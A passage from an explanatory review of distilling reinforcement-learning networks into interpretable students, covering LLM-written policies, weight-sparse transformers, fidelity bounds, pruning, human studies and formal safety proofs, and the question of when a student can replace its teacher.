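It also halved the distance from the target at which the paddle stops moving. The score rose from −8 to 18 out of 21 after seven queries and about 25,000 game steps.

The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO trained for 100,000 steps. When PPO trained for 20 million steps, the programs still won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These results use the best single episode in each run, so they may overstate the performance of a program that got lucky once. Revision was also unreliable. 72% of episodes scored below the best earlier program in their run, so it was essential to keep that program. The programs took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, compared with 76.5 microseconds for the PPO network and 1.29 seconds for a language model that picks every action itself.

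For simulated robots, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes only a list of features φ, such as body tilt or a repeating timing signal. A random search then fits a matrix of weights W to the reward, and the policy is

action = W × φ(observation, time)

with the result clipped to the permitted range. This separates the structure of a policy, which is hard to search, from its numbers, which are easier to fit. The half-cheetah controller earned 3,959, about as much as Bastani and colleagues' distilled tree, though the versions of the task may differ. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare these controllers with PPO. They also point out that some returns are misleading. Their two-legged walker earned 1,389 but moved only about 3 metres in 1,000 steps, because the task pays the robot for staying upright.

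Keeping the constants separate also makes programs easier to repair. When changes to the physics of the game Flappy Bird broke a program, refitting its constants restored full performance in three of five cases without another query. Refitting couldn't fix the program for reversed gravity, which requires different logic.

### How strong the newer programs are

Newer language models write better programs than GPT-4o did. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra received the source code of each task and wrote, tested and revised policies by itself. Its programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks. On a LunarLander with continuous engine power, they scored 290 on average, compared with 228 for PPO, and reached PPO's level after about 20,000 steps instead of 2.1 million.

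The LunarLander result is hard to dismiss, although some of the other baselines were poor. On a key-and-door task, for example, the deep Q-network never succeeded, while the programs could remember what they had seen earlier.

Access to the source code made little difference on many of the tasks. Without it, the LunarLander programs averaged 291. LunarLander is a popular benchmark that probably appears many times in GPT-6 Astra's training data, so a new industrial machine would be a more demanding test.

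*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) compared ten language models on 27 control tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best set of programs averaged 0.728 and PPO averaged 0.656, although PPO had only a million steps per task and one training run. The weakest model's programs averaged 0.443. Building the best set took 23 hours, compared with about five for PPO.

The researchers call the language model a teacher because its knowledge ends up in the program. To test this, they kept one model in charge of the experiments and changed only the model that proposed programs. Two strong proposers led to scores of 0.718 and 0.705, and two weaker ones to 0.642 and 0.646. This shows that better models propose better programs, but not that the programs imitate the models, because programs are selected by their score in the environment and nothing rewards agreement with the language model.

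The record of revisions helps explain why the approach works. In the median run among those that improved, the first improvement supplied 90.9% of the total gain. Changes to a program's structure succeeded about as often as changes to its numbers, but successful structural changes typically contributed about six times as much. A language model can propose a sensible structure directly, which gradient methods can't do and random edits do only by luck.

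This makes language models a real alternative to neural teachers. Both help with the hard part of finding a good program, but a language model does it without a trained policy to copy. The experiments don't include VIPER or PROPEL, so they don't show which approach gives the better policy at a fixed size. The two could also be combined, for example by having a language model write PROPEL's starting program.

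Precise movement remains a weakness of policies built by language models. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra build policies from fixed recordings, without any play. These policies averaged 17.4 on robot-hand tasks, half the 34.8 of a network trained by behaviour cloning. They averaged 59.9 on running and hopping robots, compared with 64.8 for cloning and 80.6 for the best reinforcement learning method.

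For half-cheetah, one of the policies was a kernel regression, which predicts an action from similar recorded states. The coding agent had resorted to imitation, and the resulting policy is hardly readable because it consists of a table of data and a formula.

### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

Language models are often trained to imitate other language models. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher grades each token (a word or part of one) by the probability the teacher would have given it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration and cites results for the Qwen3 models in which this method scored 74.4% on a mathematics test after 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning after 17,920. However, the student is also a large neural network, so it is no easier to interpret than its teacher.

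Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, try to make the network itself readable. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron affects many others. In the paper's sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number it keeps.

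To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. At equal overall performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense one.

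The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another records whether the mark was single or double. An attention head, a component that retrieves information from earlier text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. This suggests that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, so an interpretable model can reveal weaknesses in an uninterpretable one even when neither was trained to imitate the other.

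Those models trained from scratch. To study a dense model that already exists, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before each attention or feed-forward block. The bridge's encoder turns dense activity into sparse activity using a linear map, and then zeroes all but the largest values. Its decoder is a linear map in the other direction. Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

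- the sparse model's ordinary error in predicting the next token;
- the error of the bridges when they translate each model's activity into the other's;
- the mismatch between the dense model's output and that of a hybrid that starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one;
- the same mismatch for a hybrid that starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, which could be combined in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Training uses only hybrids with a single crossing.

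This form of imitation requires the student to match more than the dense model's actions. The student must also be able to continue a computation that the dense model began, which would be hard if it reached the right answers by an unrelated method. Training therefore requires full access to the dense model's internal activity, whereas DAgger needs only its outputs.

The bridges also let researchers test an explanation directly. Gao and colleagues found the sparse channel that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from "double" to "single", and sent the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These are only two examples from a four-layer model. The 16-fold figure comes from sparse models without bridges, so it may not hold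 for the circuits of a bridged model.

The sparse model is a surrogate for the dense model rather than a replacement, mainly because it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of sparsity ever to become as efficient as dense networks. The sparse model is therefore valuable only to the extent that it describes the dense one correctly.

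An interpretable model made from a language model may not work the same way as the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in GPT-2 sparse without trying to preserve its original circuits, and the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only about 40–50%. This is a problem for someone who wants to explain the original model rather than use the sparse one.

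Even sparse models are only partly readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for at most 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the output, compared with 0–3% in dense models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For now, bridges can be used to study small language models, or perhaps one narrow behaviour of a large one.

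## When the student can replace the teacher

After training, someone has to decide whether the student can take over and the network can go. The case for switching off the network has four premises:

1. The student earns enough return by itself.
2. It keeps working in situations that training did not cover.
3. The people responsible for it can read it.
4. They can show that it is safe without referring to the teacher.

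Some uses need only some of the four premises to hold. A tree that only has to run on a cheap chip can be unreadable, and a Pong player doesn't need a safety proof. But people who recommend interpretable policies for cars or power grids usually have all four in mind, and a good result on one premise is weak evidence for the others.

### Agreement with the teacher is a poor test of return

Fidelity is easy to measure, so it is tempting to accept a student because it nearly always agrees with a good teacher. Garrido-Merchán calculated how much return such a student could lose. The calculation was meant for rule lists, but it works for any student that always takes the same action in the same state. It starts from an exact identity:

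teacher's return − student's return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × A(s)

The sum runs over the states where the student and teacher disagree. The weight d(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. A(s) is what the student would gain by taking the teacher's action once and then following its own policy. VIPER relies on this identity with the roles reversed, using the student's states and the teacher's values.

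If R is the largest reward and no reward is below −R, then A(s) is at most 2R/(1 − γ). Assuming this worst case in every state gives

lost return ≤ 2Rε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the rate of disagreement on the teacher's states. This is the discounted counterpart of the εT² bound for cloning, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the episode length.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 200 at 1% disagreement, although no policy can earn more than 100. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires 99.995% agreement. The bound's factor of 2 is needed only if rewards can be negative. Without it, the bound at 1% disagreement is 100, so the student could still lose everything, and guaranteeing a loss below 1 still requires 99.99% agreement.

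The bound is this loose because it assumes that every disagreement does the greatest possible harm. Suppose the student disagrees in 1% of states, but would gain only 0.5 on average by taking the teacher's action there. The identity then gives a loss of 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, not 200. Garrido-Merchán calculated the actual gains for a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states. The resulting bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter, and it was informative in all fifteen runs.

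However, this calculation needs a complete model of the task and the student's value in every state. Anyone who has those values can calculate the student's return directly, so the tighter bound isn't needed to decide whether to replace the teacher. The bound is more useful for identifying which disagreements with the teacher most reduce the student's return.

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) give an example of how widely fidelity and return can diverge. They distilled a network that plays small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the hardest battle, the policy controls eight marines.

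| Student | Agreement with the teacher | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree trained with VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree trained with DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree trained with their method, FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour model trained with FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine trained with FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The VIPER tree and the support vector machine (a classifier that separates actions with boundaries in the input space) agree with the teacher almost equally often, but one almost never wins and the other wins nearly four games in five. The type of model can't fully explain this gap, because the VIPER and DAgger trees also differ greatly. Fidelity counts every decision equally, and Liu and colleagues define it on the states that the teacher visits, so it doesn't measure what the student does after its own mistakes. In an easier battle with three marines, the VIPER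 tree agreed with the teacher on only 66.0% of decisions but won 77.8% of its games.

Liu and colleagues were interested in surrogates. They argue that VIPER favours return over fidelity, so its tree often gives reasons for an action that the network didn't take. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the tree's policy differs from the network's. With three marines, this gave a tree that agreed with the network 89.3% of the time and won 87.7% of its games. FIPE also keeps a small library of candidate policies and ranks them by short tests, so the penalty may not fully explain these results. They acknowledge that their students win less often than the network and can't entirely replace it.

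A replacement therefore has to be judged by running it on the task. The usual thresholds for how much return is enough are partly arbitrary. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, the tree for a two-legged walking robot scored 1,815, which passes the threshold of 1,500 used there but would fail the threshold of 2,000 in the 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues. In an engineering project, the threshold should be based on what the machine has to do.

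### Situations that training did not cover

A student with high return and high fidelity can still rely on something that is true only during training. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gives an Atari example. Its method, INTERPRETER, distils a network into a tree and prints the tree as a Python program. Each test in the tree can use either one input or the difference between two, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's.

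In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle. This works well in the normal game because the opponent follows the ball so closely that the paddle's height and the ball's height are 99.9% correlated. In a modified version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and policies with this shortcut play badly. When the researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height, the program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer got worse in the modified one.

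Comparing the student with its teacher probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because neural Pong players often learn the same shortcut. The program made the problem easy to find and fix.

Some students do work in new situations. Garrido-Merchán's nine-rule list for the key-and-door game, trained on an 8 × 8 grid, had an average return of 0.947 on 6 × 6 grids and 0.988 on 16 × 16 grids. Its inputs are relations such as the direction of the key, which mean the same thing on a grid of any size. But grid size is only one kind of change, and the researcher chose inputs that suit it. The list might fail if the door needed two keys, for example.

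No set of tests covers every new situation. In the simplified Pong experiment described earlier, the 31-node tree scored perfectly in testing, but a solver then found a starting position from which it loses. People can look for such cases by reading the policy or by trying to prove that there are none.

### Measuring readability without readers

The 2025 benchmark considers a policy interpretable if a person can work out what it will do, a property called simulatability. The person might want to calculate one action or read the entire policy. These tasks are very different for a tree, because a single decision follows only one path. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so the benchmark instead measures how long a computer takes to choose an action and how many bytes the policy takes up.

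Kohler and colleagues took existing networks for 16 tasks and distilled them into four kinds of student:

- linear rules;
- ordinary decision trees, with 4 to 128 nodes;
- oblique trees of the same sizes, whose tests can combine several inputs;
- small neural networks in four sizes.

The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots, and four Atari games with object positions as inputs. The training methods were cloning, DAgger, and DAgger with VIPER's weights, using 50,000 or 100,000 samples. Not every method suited every teacher, but the experiments still produced about 40,000 policies.

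Before measuring a policy, the researchers rewrote it as plain Python that carries out one operation at a time, a step they call "unfolding". Without it, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements whatever their size, because a software library can do a great deal of arithmetic in one fast command. The choice of software also has a large effect on timing. INTERPRETER's 64-node trees took 79 microseconds per action in plain Python and 236 in a standard machine learning library.

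No kind of policy was best overall. Trees were more interpretable than networks when judged by speed, but some networks were more interpretable when judged by size. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong.

Simpler policies didn't always get less reward. In LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without doing worse, and in Pong the least interpretable students failed to solve the game. The students almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but usually fell short on the robots and Atari games. No student solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how interpretable a good policy could be, especially when interpretability was judged by speed.

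The researchers argue that their measures are sound because they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people, which found that trees are easier to understand than equations and that a tree's size matters. This gives the measures some support, but the benchmark itself had no human readers, and at least part of the earlier work concerned models that classify data, not policies that control something over time.

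Time and size also don't measure how easily a person can understand what a policy means. The INTERPRETER researchers distilled a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Their program matches the rule perfectly with five tests, so it is small and fast. But its first test subtracts the days since sowing from a nitrogen figure and compares the result with −17.5, which is much harder to understand than the three-dose schedule. An agronomist confirmed that the program relies on sensible inputs, but this doesn't show that a person can follow the program.

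### Making trees smaller

Pruning a distilled tree is the obvious way to make it more readable. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures readability by the number of leaves and compares three methods. One cuts the tree off at a maximum depth. Another stops splitting where nearly all the training examples have the same action. After either kind of cut, the algorithm merges neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

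The third method, called DACP, also uses the reward:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge redundant leaves.
3. Run the smaller tree. Keep it if the reward has not fallen too far.
4. Otherwise, restore the nodes, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Continue until no more nodes can go.

Two settings limit how much reward the tree can lose, one in a single step and the other in total. For a tree that starts with a reward of 200, the limits might be 10 and 40.

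DACP did best on most tasks. It reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without hurting its performance. On most tasks, the reward fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply once the tree became too small. A version of LunarLander with continuous engine power gave less regular results:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
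| 33 | 194.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |

The 32-leaf tree keeps 87% of the original tree's reward with about 3% of its leaves, and its reward is just above the usual threshold of 200. That makes it a good choice if readability matters. But relying on this one score would be risky, because removing a single leaf lowers the reward by 38 points and the results varied a great deal (206.4 ± 91.0 for this tree). It makes sense to test the chosen tree again on new episodes.

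Pruning by use can also remove branches that handle rare emergencies. These branches get few visits, so they are among the first that DACP tries to remove, and checking the reward protects them only if the emergency occurs during the check. Pruning could therefore make a tree easier to read but worse in the situations that people worry about most. One remedy would be to include difficult starting states in step 3.

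### Is a 769-node tree readable?

VIPER's best-known tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes, of which 384 are tests and 385 are leaves. Bastani and colleagues limited the depth to 16, so a person could trace any one decision with at most 16 comparisons, but they couldn't take in the whole strategy. Written as nested if-statements, the tree would take up about 1,150 lines, and the same action would appear in many places for different reasons. The INTERPRETER researchers likewise argue that large VIPER trees don't count as interpretable, since people can't simulate them.

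Part of the problem is that ordinary trees test one input at a time. For rule lists with the same limitation, which divide each of d inputs into B intervals, Garrido-Merchán proves that the disagreement with the network can shrink in proportion to 1/B, but copying a slanted boundary can require a number of rules that grows as B to the power d − 1. In cart-pole, which has four inputs, halving the disagreement could take about eight times as many rules. Fidelity therefore conflicts with readability, and the conflict gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

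INTERPRETER avoids some of this by using tests that combine two inputs. It can check whether the paddle is above the ball with one test on the difference between their heights, while an ordinary tree has to approximate that with a series of separate tests on each height. INTERPRETER programs with as few as 16 nodes beat their teachers in Pong and two other Atari games. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the teacher in six of eight games. The versions of Pong differ, so 16 and 769 are not directly comparable. Still, a large tree is often a sign that it is using the wrong inputs.

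These experiments also failed to reproduce one of VIPER's advantages. In Pong, trees of the same size did equally well whether or not they were trained with VIPER's weights. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that their tests used two inputs and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

### Experiments with people

In the INTERPRETER study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on whether they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings on all three. This is encouraging, but the ratings only measure how well specialists thought they understood policies for one simple game.

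Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested understanding more directly. They distilled the behaviour of agents in a search-and-rescue game into a decision tree and used the tree only as a surrogate. The 29 participants watched an agent and predicted its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Some explanations were the tree's path for the current decision, written out as text, and others were written by a language model that had been given the path.

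The odds of a correct prediction were about 18 times higher with the language model's explanation than with the written-out path, and about four times higher than with no explanation. If those two ratios are comparable, people did worse with the written-out path than with no explanation. One likely reason is that a path lists the conditions behind one action but not the agent's goal. The participants were university students, so engineers might find a tree more useful than they did.

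The same experiment gives a reason to distrust ratings of helpfulness. Some explanations came from a language model that saw examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the tree's path. Participants found these about as helpful as the path-based explanations, but the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the path-based ones. People can evidently think they understand an agent when they don't. A stronger test of a replacement policy would be to give people the entire tree and see whether they can find a fault hidden in it.

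### Proving that the student is safe

A computer can check a tree even if a person can't read it. Bastani and colleagues' proof for simplified Pong shows how. The game has a paddle at the bottom and walls on the other three sides, and its state is the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The ball starts in the upper half of a field 20 units high, and its vertical speed is always at least 1.

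1. At that speed, the ball has time to go down and come back to the upper half within 40 steps. If it always does so, the paddle never loses, because each return leads back to a situation that the proof already covers.
2. The tree's action is the same everywhere within one leaf, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces. The next state is therefore a linear function of the current one within each region, and the whole game can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".
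3. A solver called Z3 looks for a starting state from which the ball fails to come back. If it proves that there is none, the tree is safe.

The solver first found the losing case near the edge of the screen. The researchers studied it and found a region where the tree made a clearly bad choice, which their extra node at the top of the tree overrides. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. The solver then proved that neither repaired version can lose, taking less than five seconds for each.

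The neural teacher didn't have this fault, so copying had introduced it, and a proof about the teacher would not have protected against it. This is why the fourth premise requires evidence about the student alone. The researchers had that evidence here, but they could not get it for the 769-node tree because they had no equations for the Atari version of the game.

They checked that tree for robustness instead, meaning how far the inputs can change before the action does. This took less than 2.9 seconds for each of five states. The same check on a neural network, using a specialized tool, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished for the fifth after an hour. This network was trained on the same seven inputs as the tree and was separate from VIPER's teacher, which played from images.

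Kohler and colleagues object that such timings depend as much on the verification software as on the kind of policy. In their own test, which used only small networks and a single tool, verification took longer for larger and slower networks. Still, the difference in the Pong experiment is large enough that trees are probably easier to verify than networks. But robustness is a weak form of safety, since a paddle that never moves is perfectly robust and still loses every game.

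The cart-pole proofs have other limits. In a version where the cart has to move to the right, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps the pole up. But the proof covers only the first ten time steps of a 200-step episode and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to the balanced position after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor its teacher was stable, although both had perfect scores, because the reward requires only that the pole stays up. A policy can wobble forever and still get a perfect score. The researchers had to replace the teacher with a standard control algorithm that uses the equations of motion, and they gave the new tree a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action.

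They proved this tree stable whenever all four inputs are within 0.03 of zero, using a close approximation of the physics. The normal starting range is 0.05. The proof took 3.9 seconds, while a method that searches through the states one region at a time had covered almost nothing after ten minutes.

All of these proofs are about equations that model the system, so they may no longer apply if a real ball spins or a real motor responds late. People also have to choose which property to prove, and a policy that satisfies it can still be dangerous in some other way. Even so, a proof that covers every starting position is much stronger evidence than 50 perfect test games.

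### Repairing a policy by hand

Adding a node to the Pong tree was a small repair, but it would have been hard to make the same change to a network without affecting its behaviour elsewhere. INTERPRETER's programs allow similar repairs.

In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for each diver brought to the surface. Neither the network nor the distilled program brought divers up. The researchers added one line to the start of a 32-node program that makes the submarine surface when it has a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

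Return alone would not have exposed this fault, because the policy was doing what it was rewarded for. The first premise is therefore only as reliable as the reward. If the reward leaves out something people care about, they have to find the omission by watching the policy or reading it.

In Tennis, no program with up to 64 nodes could match the teacher, because the player's task is different on each side of the net. The researchers distilled a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote a rule to switch between them. This combination did better than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes. This kind of repair requires a person who understands the game as well as the code.

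An edited program is a new policy, so earlier tests and proofs no longer cover it. The Seaquest line, for instance, overrides everything below it, including any rule for avoiding an enemy overhead. Rechecking a small tree takes only seconds when a model of the environment is available. It doesn't make sense to measure the edited program's fidelity, since the edit was meant to make it act differently from the teacher.

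### When to keep the teacher

If the best student performs much worse than the network, and the task needs the network's level of performance, the network should stay in control and the tree can serve as a surrogate that explains its decisions. The StarCraft trees perform too poorly to replace the network, but they would also be poor surrogates. With 77% agreement, a tree gives the wrong action for almost one in four of the network's decisions. The explanation should at least carry a warning whenever the tree and the network disagree, which is easy to check while both are running.

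The experiment with 29 participants found that a language model can turn the tree's path into a more useful explanation. But the model can also introduce mistakes, and the participants could not reliably tell when an explanation contained false statements. An explanation for an important decision should therefore include the path itself, so that a specialist can check the explanation against it.

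A changing task is another reason to keep the teacher. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled neural networks for two tasks in a 5G mobile network, dividing radio capacity between services and deciding when to hand a phone over between cells. In their system, DeRAN, the student decides using formulas or if-then rules. The teacher keeps exploring and sends its decisions to a buffer, and the system continually refits the student to them.

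Lu and colleagues write that the student can directly replace the neural controller. The student can take over making decisions, but the design still depends on the teacher to keep up with changes in the network. Refitting the student also makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy, because it produces new rules that the engineer has not seen. The system would need to repeat its safety checks after every update, or update rarely enough for people to review the changes.

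The policy also includes learned encoders, which use the raw measurements to calculate the concepts in the rules, such as "target cell load". Experts decide which measurements each encoder may use, so an engineer has some idea of what each concept means. But an encoder could still calculate a misleading value, and reading the rules would not reveal it.

DeRAN's student also needs a safety filter. It is trained to match the teacher rather than to obey the network's limits, so it can choose actions that break those limits. The filter first corrects any action that violates a written rule. If a separate risk estimator still detects a danger, the filter substitutes an action that has already passed verification. This may well be good engineering, but the evidence for safety has to cover the filter and the risk estimator as well as the student.

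On a live test network, the student earned 78% of the teacher's reward when dividing capacity and 87% when handing phones over between cells. Whether that is enough depends on what the lower reward means for users. An operator might accept slightly slower downloads, but not dropped emergency calls, in exchange for rules that staff can audit.

If the task is stable and the student passes its tests, engineers can switch off the teacher network and store it with its training code and the simulator. Storage costs very little, and if the task changes later, they can train the old network further and distil it again. For a small change, such as a new speed limit, editing one threshold in the tree may be enough.
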